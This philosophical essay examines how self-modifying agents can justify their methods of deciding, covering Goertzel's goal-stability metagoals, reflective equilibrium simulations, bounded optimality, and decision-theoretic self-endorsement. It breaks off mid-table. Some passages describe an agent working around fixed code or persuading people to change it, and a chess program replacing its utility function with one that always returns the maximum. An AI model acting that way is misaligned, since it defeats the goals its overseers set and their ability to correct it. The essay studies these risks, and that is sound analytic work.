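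Revising "until nothing calls for change" therefore involves three separate conditions. A resting point must exist, there must be only one if the answer isn't to depend on where the agent began, and the agent's own revisions must lead to it. All three rules have a resting point, but a rule with a jump in it can have none, just as no probability was right for the self-defeating statement X.

One condition secures all three at once. An operation *F* is a contraction if there is a number *c* below 1 such that

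*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every *x* and *y*, where *d* is the distance between two points. The contraction mapping theorem states that such an operation has exactly one fixed point, and that repeating the operation approaches it from any start, as long as the space has no missing points. The proof is short. If the first revision moves the agent a distance *s*, the next moves it at most *cs*, the one after that at most *c*²*s*, and all of them together at most *s*/(1 − *c*), so the agent has to settle down. There can't be two fixed points, because the operation would leave them where they are when it ought to bring them closer.

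The rule 0.5*x* + 0.2 is a contraction with *c* = 0.5. The rule 1 − *x* is not a contraction, because it leaves all distances unchanged. The rule *x*² isn't one either, because it moves 0.9 and 0.8 further apart, to 0.81 and 0.64.

### Goals that change less each time

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel applies this theorem to an agent's goals in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). He doubts that designers can keep an advanced system's goals stable by making part of its code unchangeable, because the system could adjust its other code to work around the fixed part, or persuade someone to change that part. He would instead give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals should change, and describes the result as roughly a reflective equilibrium.

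The system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals, *G*, and some on the metagoal. The metagoal is to modify itself so that over each period of length *N*

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*))

Here *d* measures how different two sets of goals are, and *c* is again below 1. If *c* is 0.5 and the goals changed by 8 units in the last period, they must change by less than 4 in the next, less than 2 in the one after, and so on, so the total further change is less than 8. If *c* is 0.9, that total could approach 72, so goals could satisfy this condition and still end up far from where they began.

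Goertzel argues that the metagoal would make the whole system a contraction on average, so that it would settle into one long-run pattern of behaviour whatever its starting state. He describes his treatment as semi-formal, with proofs only sketched, and this step looks doubtful. Suppose we can place goals on a line. One system's goals might move from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2, while another's move from 10 to 11, then 11.5, then 11.75, approaching 12. Both satisfy the condition with *c* = 0.6, but they stay 10 units apart. This may suit anyone who wants to preserve a system's goals, because if every starting point led to the same place, the original goals would make no difference to the final ones.

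Outside disturbances cause another difficulty. If events keep shifting the goals by about 1 unit each period, a system that must halve its changes from 8 will fail by the third period. Goertzel expects this, and compares the system to a damped spring that keeps receiving small knocks, so its movements shrink to a steady tremor but don't stop. They shrink this way only if the metagoal has a strong enough influence and the shocks are moderate. He lists several ways the argument could fail, including rare but enormous shocks, goals that jump between several stable states, and self-modifications that gradually weaken the metagoal itself.

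The measure *d* could also miss important differences. "Keep the patients healthy" and "keep the patients' records healthy" are close if *d* compares wording, but far apart if it compares what a hospital would do. Goertzel's most flexible version lets the system revise both the metagoal and the measure, provided that each changes less than it did the time before. The system uses its old measure to judge how far the new one has moved, so if the old measure misses some difference, the system could accept a new one that misses more.

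He also proposes metagoals for systems whose goals should drift slowly. In one, the designer sets a target for how much the goals may vary over an interval, and the system brings its estimate of their greatest plausible variation closer to the target each time. If the target is 5 and the estimate is 13, the gap is 8. With *c* = 0.5, the gap should shrink to at most 4, so the next estimate should lie between 1 and 9. Taken literally, this metagoal would also require a system to let its goals vary more if its estimate were below the target.

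Another metagoal caps each change at a fixed size *k*. It relies on Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The theorem applies only if the system's possible states stay within a limited region, if a weighted average of two possible states is also possible, and if small changes in the system lead to small changes in what it later does. Goertzel thinks hardware limits could ensure the first condition. On the third condition, he points out that even if a single decision can send a system in very different directions, the probabilities of those directions may still change smoothly.

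Like Brouwer's theorem, Schauder's doesn't show how to find the fixed point, so the system would have to search for it, perhaps by simulating many altered versions of itself. That would give it a reason to stay simple enough for its simulations to predict. The cap on each change limits how fast the drift happens but not how far it goes, since a thousand changes of 0.01 can add up to 10.

Goertzel guesses that a system with human-level abilities would often find it fairly easy to keep its goals stable, and that controlled drift would be harder. He offers no experiments, and the first guess seems optimistic, since stability depends almost entirely on whether the metagoal outweighs the disturbances in a particular system. His aim also differs from the coherentist's. An agent in reflective equilibrium stops changing because it no longer finds anything wrong, whereas a system with Goertzel's metagoal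 has a reason to stop even if it still finds something wrong. It would be hard to tell from the system's behaviour alone which had happened.

### Agents that start alike and end apart

Reflection may not be a contraction, because the method leaves some choices open. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the instruction to bring them into agreement doesn't specify which one to revise. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model to find out how much these choices matter.

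In their model, a case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest proportion of features in which a case can differ from the central one and still be covered. The principle with centre YYYY and tolerance 0.25 covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one feature. Some cases also carry an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

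Each agent starts with a principle and takes the cases one at a time. If it has no intuition about a case, or if the intuition agrees with the principle, it sorts the case by the principle. If they conflict, it has four options:

- move the centre of the principle;
- widen or narrow the tolerance;
- drop the intuition;
- put the case aside, and drop the intuition when the case comes up again.

A changed principle must still fit every case the agent has already sorted. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose these rules so that every agent always reaches an equilibrium, where it has sorted all the cases and none conflicts with its principle. They wanted to know whether different agents would reach the same equilibrium.

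Suppose two agents both hold the principle with centre YYYN and tolerance 0.25, and both feel that they should accept NYYY. That case differs from the centre in two of four features, so the principle excludes it. Each agent can include it by changing one feature of the centre, to either NYYN or YYYY. If they choose differently and then consider YNYY, about which neither has an intuition, the agent with centre YYYY accepts it and the other rejects it. Each agent's verdict then restricts every later change it makes to its principle, so the two may never hold the same principle again.

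Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents that did not communicate. When the agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Agents that started with the same principle diverged less, but they still diverged. The divergence grew when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each conflict gave the agents another chance to choose differently. Agents that mostly adjusted their tolerance stayed closer together than agents that mostly moved the centre, but some narrowed their tolerance so far that they accepted nothing.

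The communities did best when their members shared a starting principle, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of the features and the order of the cases. Even agents with the same principle, intuitions and order of cases could reach different conclusions. Giving the intuitions a common pattern, in which a case needed a particular feature to be accepted, helped only when agents had intuitions about few cases.

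The model may exaggerate the effect of early accidents, because its agents can never reopen a verdict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter regard this as a simplification that makes equilibrium easier to reach. That is true for a single agent, but the restriction also prevents two agents from undoing the choices that first separated them. The agents also have no background theories to consult, so the model is closer to a narrow equilibrium than to the wide one that Rawls favoured. Still, it shows that agents can start from the same point, apply the method faultlessly and reach different results.

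Two copies of a self-modifying planner could therefore start with the same code and settle on different methods because they met their problems in a different order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents would agree more often if they could communicate, and they mention legal precedent, where each court's decisions constrain later ones. Copies of a planner could share their verdicts in the same way and would then agree more often, but the verdict they shared might depend only on which copy judged first.

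### Bad judgements that also cohere

If there are many resting points, some of them are presumably bad. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a person's judgements could fit together perfectly and still be fiction. For instance, someone might sincerely and confidently judge that random killing is a duty, and find principles to match.

The same can happen with a method of reasoning. Under the first assumption about the urn, a method that has succeeded *S* times and failed *F* times will succeed next time with probability (*S* + 1)/(*S* + *F* + 2). After 98 successes and no failures, that is 99/100. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines minds that think an event less likely the more often it has happened. Asked why they keep using beliefs that never work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Such a mind might use (*F* + 1)/(*S* + *F* + 2). After 98 failures and no successes,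 it too would give its method a 99 per cent chance of working next time, and that estimate would fall only if the method began to succeed.

Coherentists reply that an equilibrium counts for more when the agent has had to defend it against serious alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Brandt's objection applies most naturally to a narrow equilibrium. In a wide one, the advocate of random killing would have to face those alternatives and what is known about how people come to hold such views. Catherine Elgin adds that commitments that were plausible before any theorising should keep some weight, so the agent can't achieve coherence just by ignoring what doesn't fit. A planner's observations could serve this purpose, since the planner doesn't choose what its sensors report.

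These replies work for agents whose errors are limited, but they do little to correct the backward reasoner, which can draw the wrong lesson from every argument and observation. Trying to exclude such agents by deciding in advance which judgements may enter the process would restart the regress, because that standard would need a defence too. This is why T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's main defenders, holds that no class of judgements should count as justified, or be left out, before the process begins.

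Scanlon also denies that reaching an equilibrium conscientiously is enough to justify it. If two people's equilibria conflict, each can look for the point where they diverged and ask who made the better choice there. Each will use their own judgement, but they may find a mistake both can recognise. If they find none, Scanlon is prepared to say that both views are equally justified.

That policy is sensible for people who share most of their ways of reasoning. It doesn't help the backward reasoner, which would misjudge the comparison as well. Yudkowsky says that one lesson of such cases is not to be born with a stupid prior, or bad set of starting beliefs, though he doubts that this will satisfy philosophers. A designer can act on that advice before the agent starts running, but an agent that already has such a prior would probably judge it to be excellent and see no reason to change it.

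## The view that the regress stops at something the agent does not examine

An agent with backward rules of learning can't find its mistake, because it uses the same rules to look for it. Ordinary agents have a milder form of this problem. Their time and memory are limited, so they always act on some rule or belief that they haven't tested. On one view, the regress stops at these untested rules and beliefs. The agent thinks about how to think up to a point, and then uses what it has. This clearly describes what agents do, but it is less clear that they can be justified in stopping there, since an agent can stop without having a reason to, as when someone falls asleep over a calculation.

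### Improving the planner while a predator approaches

The essay *embedded self justification or something like that*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, opens with a parable in three parts. An agent that spends much of its time on one slow computation pauses to look for a faster algorithm and finds one almost at once. The new algorithm takes roughly *N*ⁿ⁻¹ steps instead of *N*ⁿ, so if *N* is 100, the work takes about a hundredth of the time. The agent then builds a procedure for deciding when to do such research. This procedure also uses resources, so the agent looks for a better one and finds it. By the third part, the agent is working several levels above the original computation and has hardly moved for a very long time, and a fast, stupid predator eats it.

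After each part, nostalgebraist asks whether the agent could have anticipated the result and acted on that knowledge. One reader answered that a faster algorithm has a break-even point. Suppose the algorithm took 50,000 steps to find and cuts each decision from 1,000 steps to 10. It saves 990 steps per decision, so the total saved exceeds 50,000 by the 51st decision. But the agent can calculate this only after finding the algorithm. Before searching, it would have to estimate its chances of finding one, and it would need a method for making such estimates.

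nostalgebraist divides an agent's model of its situation into an interior and a boundary. The interior contains whatever the agent treats as open to improvement and has judged by some further procedure. The boundary is the outermost layer, where a lack of resources stops the testing. For example, a business might review its projects, and then review how well its reviews work. If it never reviews the second kind of review, the method it uses there is on the boundary. Testing that method would move it into the interior, but the method of testing would then be on the boundary instead. An agent that explains why it spent an hour as it did will therefore end up citing something on the boundary.

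The boundary is likely to be crude as well as untested. Each new level has more to describe because it covers everything below it, but all the levels share the same finite resources. nostalgebraist compares the outermost level to a cartoon of a stick figure in a lab coat, and asks whether any knowledge of the right way to handle all these levels could be small enough to fit inside the agent being judged.

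Work on metareasoning supports the claim that limited resources force the regress to stop. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the familiar regress in which an agent uses resources to evaluate its policies at every level. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three basic problems are computationally hard. In one of them, an agent must divide its thinking time among several tasks, each with an algorithm that can stop at any moment with a usable answer. Hardness results usually concern the worst cases, so many everyday versions of these problems may be manageable. But the results suggest that an agent can't count on the higher levels being easier than the lower ones.

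None of this justifies stopping at any particular level. The predator example shows that the agent should have stopped sooner, but not how it could have known when to stop.

### Floors and ceilings

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, replied to the essay by distinguishing two kinds of boundary. Floors are foundations, such as a set of axioms or the rules of probability. Ceilings are fast heuristics that determine what to think about next, without any further thought about whether that is the right choice.

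His example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its floor is the model of the game that it uses to search through possible continuations. Its ceiling is a pair of neural networks, one that proposes moves and one that evaluates positions. The program can improve the networks easily and often by observing what the search finds, which in turn improves the search. Changing the networks does not affect the model of the game, but changing the model would alter what every search finds, and therefore the networks too. Demski therefore thinks it is relatively safe for an agent to adjust its ceilings and relatively dangerous to adjust its floors.

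Floors and ceilings also present different obstacles. An agent that tries to examine its floor runs into problems of self-reference, such as the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle with ceilings is the amount of computation. Demski mentions logical induction, a method of learning which heuristics to trust that in a sense needs no further level above it, but it is so slow that he identifies it with the agent that gets eaten.

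nostalgebraist welcomed the distinction but wanted a theory of the ceilings that real agents have. Such a theory couldn't start with an ideal and leave the practical limits for later, because an agent can't justify a split-second choice by a standard that takes an hour to apply. Suppose a heuristic makes ten choices a second, and properly checking one of them takes a second. Even an agent that did nothing but check would fall nine choices further behind every second. A stronger agent might be able to justify all these choices, but the agent that made them couldn't. nostalgebraist therefore hopes for a theory that we could distil into rules as fast as the choices they govern, and thinks that an "impractically slow but working version" of it would be a contradiction in terms.

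This seems too strict, because the agent can check the heuristic without checking every use of it. It could review a hundred of its choices overnight and, if 95 were good, keep using the heuristic the next day. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes similar agents, which rationally select "laws of thought" that determine how they reason automatically. In the short run, the time available sets an upper limit on how rational such an agent can be. Its constitution, meaning the mental states that its laws allow, sets a lower limit, which is the rationality it gets without spending any time or attention. The agent may therefore have no time to examine a rule when it acts, but still follow the rule because it examined it earlier.

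An agent that has checked its heuristics has some justification for relying on them. It has less justification for relying on the method it used to check them, which it has not examined. Checking also works better for planning heuristics than for the model used to evaluate plans. If AlphaGo's model of the game contained a wrong rule, the program would score its own moves by that rule and might not detect the error.

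Another reader thought the ceiling of AlphaGo was the fixed rule for updating its networks, since that rule is the highest level of the program and the program can't examine it. On this reading, the networks aren't on the boundary. Whatever we call it, the update rule is a clear case of something an agent uses without examining, though the people who chose it presumably had reasons.

### A procedure that works on itself

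One reader objected that the agent in the parable never needed a separate meta-level procedure, because it already had a way of choosing how to choose, which it used to decide that it needed one. It could have let that existing procedure improve itself, and then anything it learned about making decisions would also have helped it decide how to make them. The Gödel machine removes the separation between levels in much the same way.

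nostalgebraist replied that no agent makes all its decisions, big and small, with a single function. A function good enough to work in general must have many parts, and we could call some of the things those parts do decisions as well. For instance, a planner that is choosing a route also has to settle which road to consider next. It can't use the whole planner to settle that, because considering roads is part of running the planner. The parable was about something more ordinary, in which an agent takes resources away from doing a task to think about better ways of doing it.

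The reader answered that the parts don't matter as long as one of them can already reason about improving the agent. That part then has a built-in way of judging whether an improvement is worth attempting. So the agent's decisions above its highest level aren't simply arbitrary, since whatever produced the agent had treated further levels as irrelevant.

The reader compared this with machine learning, where engineers often use a search program to choose the settings of a learning system. The search program has its own settings, but hardly anyone optimises them. The returns seem to diminish at each level, while the work multiplies. If each level has to compare ten versions of the level below, three levels take 1,000 trials and six take a million. The reader admitted that nobody has proved the returns always diminish. Engineers' confidence that they do is another belief on the boundary, because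 it rests only on the pattern having held so far.

Both seem partly right. A self-improving procedure removes the need for an endless series of separate procedures, but the agent still judges each proposed change with the procedure it has at the time, and it can't test all of that procedure first. The reader, borrowing from Yudkowsky's essay, advised using all of one's present ability and hoping for the best. nostalgebraist largely accepted this and agreed that it can be better than working on exactly *N* levels and then deciding arbitrarily.

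### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a rule about how to act and then follows it. But considering a rule is itself a practice, which people can do intelligently or stupidly. If she had to consider a second rule in order to consider the first one intelligently, she would need a third rule to consider the second, and so on, and she could never begin. Ryle concluded that some intelligent actions don't have any such thought before them.

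The psychologist Edwin Guthrie made a related complaint about Edward Tolman's theory that rats find food by building a mental map. If every action needs a thought to cause it, Guthrie asked, what causes the thought?

Philosophers still disagree about how much Ryle's argument proves. In *Regarding a Regress* (2013), Cath defends intellectualism, which in its modern form holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. He argues that the regress argument fails if it assumes that people must contemplate a fact before they can use it. He argues that a more careful version, which replaces contemplating knowledge with employing it, fails as well. An intellectualist can say that a cyclist uses what she knows about balance without stopping to consider it.

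This dispute matters less for the regress of deciding how to decide, because an intellectualist who gives this reply also accepts that people can act intelligently without deliberating first. Ryle's argument therefore shows that an agent needs some abilities it can use without prior thought, and that using them needn't be irrational. But it doesn't distinguish good unexamined habits from bad ones, so it can't justify relying on any particular habit.

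### What would make it rational to stop

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". This sounds paradoxical, and philosophers have looked for a better description of an agent that stops thinking when it should.

According to Thorstad, Jon Elster proposes that the agent decide at some level to stop deliberating, and then act by satisficing. Thorstad thinks this assumes what it should prove. An agent that acts without deliberating has no guarantee that the result will be good enough. Satisficing also requires further choices. A traveller looking for a hotel, for example, has to set a price limit, choose which hotels to look at first, and decide whether to relax the limit if nothing turns up. She could deliberate about each of these, so the regress continues.

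*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) proposes avoiding the regress "by accepting sub-optimality at the highest level", and only there. It also questions whether "optimal" means anything when someone could always extend the analysis. Deliberation ends when the agent finds an argument that it should act now. This gives the agent a reason to stop, but the reason may be poor, and the agent may have left out much that was relevant.

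Lin concludes that deliberation must end after finitely many steps, and that the agent is justified in ending it once further thought about how to decide no longer obviously dominates one of the available acts. One option dominates another, in the usual sense, if it is at least as good however things turn out and sometimes better. If Lin means dominance in this sense, his condition is lenient. In the earlier choice between a certain 10 and a gamble on 0 or 16, finding out the gamble's result costs 1. An agent that finds out first gets 12 on average, but half the time it gets 9, less than the 10 it could have taken at once. Further thought therefore doesn't dominate taking the 10, so the agent may stop, even though continuing would be better on average.

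If the agent must check that the condition holds, the check is itself further deliberation. The agent avoids this if the condition only has to be true, because it can then be justified in stopping without knowing that the condition holds. This fits Lin's appeal to adaptive rationality, on which a simple rule is rational if it suits the environment in which the agent uses it, so an agent can have a good stopping rule by luck.

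Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, points out that every decision is forced, because an agent must either decide now or go on deliberating. Harris's advice is "when forced, do your best". Someone who sees a five-cent piece in the gutter doesn't have to accept infinitely many decision rules before picking it up. The weakness is that an agent's best can be very bad. In one of Harris's examples, Toby has set fire to some oil in a saucepan and believes, on good evidence, that water will put it out. Harris thinks that, given his state of mind, Toby ought to throw water on it, although this will make the fire worse. Toby is justified in acting without a long inquiry while his kitchen burns, but that doesn't make his unexamined belief about water any safer.

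Thorstad also applies level separation to the regress. On this view, an agent faces a decision problem at a given level only if it has options there. People probably face only the first few levels, because they either can't respond to higher-order considerations or respond too automatically for it to count as choosing. Above those levels, people stop because they can't continue, so their stopping needs no justification. At the levels they do face, stopping is rational if it has the highest expected utility. For example, it may be rational to do no twelfth-order deliberation. People don't need elaborate beliefs about their own thinking to stop rationally, since feelings such as doubt or confidence can guide when they reconsider.

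This seems the most convincing account of ordinary human decisions, because it makes the series short and gives each level a definite standard. It is less reassuring for a self-modifying agent. If the agent can give itself the ability to deliberate at a fourth level, deciding whether to do so is a real choice at the third level, and the agent's limits no longer determine how many problems it faces. Thorstad also allows that some Bayesians may think agents face problems at every level.

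### Judging the whole program

If an agent can't justify each decision to stop, bounded optimality lets us ask instead for a justification of the program that makes those decisions. Russell and Subramanian argue that, as long as we look at one decision at a time, it is hard to see how an agent could justify using anything less than the best sequence of computations. The difficulty goes away when we consider the design of a program that will face many situations. In symbols, the bounded-optimal program for a machine *M* is

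*l*(opt) = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that *M* can run

Here **E** is the set of environments the machine might face, with their probabilities, and *V* is the expected utility when *M* runs *l* in them. The definition requires only something the machine can do. No program on an ordinary computer can always find the best chess move before its time runs out, but some program must have the best expected results on that computer under tournament rules, and that program is bounded-optimal.

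Their main example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine uses the answer from the best rule it has finished, or earns nothing if it has finished none. The table shows what four programs earn per letter when the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the first 10 seconds, or in the first 20.

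| Program | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second rule only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second rule only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

Russell and Subramanian calculate the 0.25 for running all three rules, and the other values follow from the same formula. The 5-second rule, for example, finishes in time for half the letters in the faster office, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other order or combination of the rules does better there, so a machine that always runs the 5-second rule and then stops is bounded-optimal, even though it has no reason for stopping. In the slower office, the same program falls well short of the best and has no way of detecting this.

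Russell and Subramanian also place the standard, the utility function, outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program may or may not represent it. A bounded-optimal program can therefore stop deliberating at the right time without representing what it is meant to achieve. The machine is merely caused to stop, and the justification for stopping belongs to the person who chose the program.

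### Who answers for the program

Bounded optimality ends the regress for the agent by passing it to the designer. The designer's problem is easy for the mail sorter because there are only a few programs to compare. For chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they haven't yet found the best one. A designer looking for a good program has to decide how to search and when to stop, and so faces the same regress.

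Passing the problem to the designer can still be worthwhile. A designer usually has more time than the program will have, and one search serves many decisions. If the designer spends 1,000 hours searching and the program then makes a billion choices, the search has taken less than four thousandths of a second per choice. The designer can also test the program against records of what happened, which the program may not have time to consult.

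The advantage shrinks if the agent is as capable as its designer. nostalgebraist assumes that a system can assess itself in any way that people can assess it, so if the system can't assess itself in some way, people can't assess it that way either. The programme of *Embedded Agency* (2019) is to develop a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. nostalgebraist thinks the assumption threatens this programme, because we might have no well-founded way to assess agents as strong as ourselves. The assumption is plausible for agents that have as much time as their designers, but it may be too simple in general, since a designer with a year can check things that an equally clever agent with a minute can't.

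Another of the essay's readers proposed that the designer justify the boundary with a theorem. The agent would have a small, unchangeable core and a computer on which the core could run programs, and it would learn how best to use that computer. The designer would prove a regret bound for the core, a limit on how much worse it does than the best strategy in some class. The core wouldn't need a complete model of the world, only hypotheses about patterns simple enough for it to represent. The theorem would justify something the agent never examines, but that justification would depend on the world containing patterns of the kind the theorem assumes, and on which strategies the designer chose to compare the core with.

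Natural selection can also produce a stopping rule, without a designer. Selection doesn't choose its methods, so the regress has no further level. Selection explains why an animal stops thinking when it does, and provides some evidence that the habit was useful, since animals that kept deliberating in front of predators left fewer descendants. Whether the habit is still justified depends on how much the animal's surroundings have changed. For a self-modifying agent, this evidence could go out of date quickly, because each change to the agent may put its old habits to new uses.

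A self-modifying agent is its own designer, so it can't leave the regress for someone else to resolve. One reader of the parable suggested letting a robot think for an hour and then run the best code it had found. If it had no good ideas by then, it could copy its old code, add a crude rule to move around at random so that predators would miss it, and think for longer. This might well save the robot, but someone still has to choose the one-hour limit.

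## Which agents endorse their own way of deciding, and what that shows

An agent that designs itself can ask whether it would choose the same design again. Demski and colleagues treat this as a test of rationality, because a decision procedure that recommends switching to another one is in some sense inconsistent. Whether any reasonable procedure passes is disputed, since every proof that one does relies on assumptions about the agent and its environment. It is also unclear how much passing shows, since bad planners can pass too.

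### A causal reasoner that rewrites itself

Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, fails the test. It rates an act by what the act would cause, and holds fixed everything the act can't affect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies the theory to an agent that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with its copy. Each player must cooperate or defect without communicating. The table shows what the agent gets.

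| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the copying has already happened, and let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. The agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so causal decision theory uses the same *p* for both acts, and defecting is worth 1 more. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

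Before it is copied, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate. The copy will have the same code, so this change will cause both of them to cooperate, and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. By the standard of causal decision theory, the agent should therefore stop using causal decision theory.

If the agent misses this chance, a later one won't help. Suppose the agent and its copy can each rewrite their own code just before the game. Each thinks its rewrite would have no effect on the other, so neither cooperates, even though two identical programs in identical positions must make the same choice. The agent wants the same thing at both times, but by the later one it can no longer affect the copy's code.

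Soares and Fallenstein use this to work out what a causal reasoner would turn itself into. Its successor would always take whichever action was best given what the agent could still affect when it rewrote itself. The successor does well against copies and predictors based on its new code, because the rewrite affects them, but it does as badly as before against those based on the original code.

In their example, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original code and could release a virus that costs each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the code shows that the agent would pay. The agent learns of this in time to make itself incapable of paying. A causal reasoner declines to do so, because the researcher's prediction comes from the old code and nothing the agent does now can change it. If the virus arrives, being unable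 to pay would only raise the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. On some ways of modelling the case, the agent would even pay $49 million to prevent anyone from making it incapable of paying.

Many decision theorists accept that defecting against one's own copy is rational. They could add that a causal reasoner behaves sensibly because it makes the rewrite exactly when doing so would help. But the problem also arises with imperfect copies. Against opponents that match an agent's choice 90 per cent of the time, agents that cooperate get an average payoff of 1.8, while agents that defect get 1.2.

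### Judging the future by the present goal

A causal reasoner would have no reason for this rewrite if nothing in its environment depended on its code. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves a result of this kind for an idealised agent that chooses two things at each step: an action, and the policy that will make the next choice. A policy is a rule that gives a response to everything the agent might have observed. The value of a policy π after a history *h* is

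*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ*v*(π′, *ha*′)

where *u*(*h*) is the utility of the history so far, *a*′ and π′ are the action and successor that π chooses, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts each further step.

The agent never modifies itself, because handing over to another policy is never strictly better than staying. Another policy could only be better if, at some later choice, it picked a better action and successor than the present policy would. No such choice exists, because the present policy by definition always picks the action and successor with the highest value, using the same measure of value.

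The proof relies on three assumptions. The agent must discount at a constant rate, the environment must be unable to read or alter the agent's program, and the agent must change only for a strict improvement, so it stays the same when there is a tie. Because the environment can't read the program, the proof doesn't cover the copy or the blackmailer.

Hibbard adopts the constant rate to keep the formula simple, but a constant rate also removes a familiar reason for self-modification. Suppose an agent counts tomorrow's utility at 0.5 of its value and the next day's at 0.4. Offered 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after, it prefers the 15, which it values at 6 today, over the 10, which it values at 5. Tomorrow it will compare 10 with 7.5 and take the 10, so today it has a reason to modify itself to make sure it waits. With constant discounting, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.25, and the agent would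 prefer the 10 on both days.

Hibbard shows that an agent can be content to stay as it is. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) go further and prove that every optimal policy of a suitable agent is essentially non-modifying. They also explain which agents are unsuitable. In their example, a program that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum.

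Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it expects to win six of its next ten games if it keeps trying, and none if it stops caring about chess.

| How the program evaluates the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it would have afterwards | 6 | 10 |
| By its present goal, assuming it would play as well as before | 6 | 6 |
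| By its present goal, predicting how it would really play | 6 | 0 |

The program in the top row replaces its goal. The program in the middle row has no reason either to replace its goal or to keep it, and might replace it by accident. Only the program in the bottom row is safe. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

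They need no penalty for self-modification, which is useful because a penalty might also discourage harmless changes such as faster code. But they assume that what the agent observes never depends on how it has modified itself, so their result doesn't cover the copied agent either.

### An agent that chooses before it looks

*Understanding Trust* tries to prove self-endorsement for agents that other agents can predict. It uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations.

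The standard example is a bet called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10. An agent that updates on the coin therefore refuses, and if it knew about the bet beforehand, it would want to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

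Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. Any such policy has the same outward behaviour as some policy without self-modification, and they assume that only behaviour affects utility, so the two policies have equal utility. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later choice, and no powerful agent could work that way in practice.

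The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. Given an observation *o*, it takes the action

π\*(*o*) = argmax E[*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*], over the actions *a* available at *o*

where π\* is the agent's own policy, whose details it may not know, and the average uses the agent's prior beliefs.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself because it considers its choices separately. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, forgetting its first choice in between but knowing which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other press is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself, so a proof of self-endorsement has to exclude cases like this.

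One way to prove that an agent endorses its own way of deciding is to assume that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. Demski and colleagues give this proof, but they object that the agent then trusts itself only because of a bold assumption that its decisions are good. Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions.

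- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a response is worth the same as doing something that looks identical from outside and then giving that response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent may not know which response belongs to the best combination of two choices, but it expects at least as much from "whichever response that is" as from the best combination itself.
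- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the response belonging to the best combination will also look best when considered alone.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will lead to.

From these it follows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

### How the proof works

In an invented example, a robot has two choices to make each day. In the morning, it can clean, or it can play with a soldering iron without connecting anything. In the evening, it can patrol or sleep. The outcomes have the following values.

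| | Patrol in the evening | Sleep in the evening |
|---|---|---|
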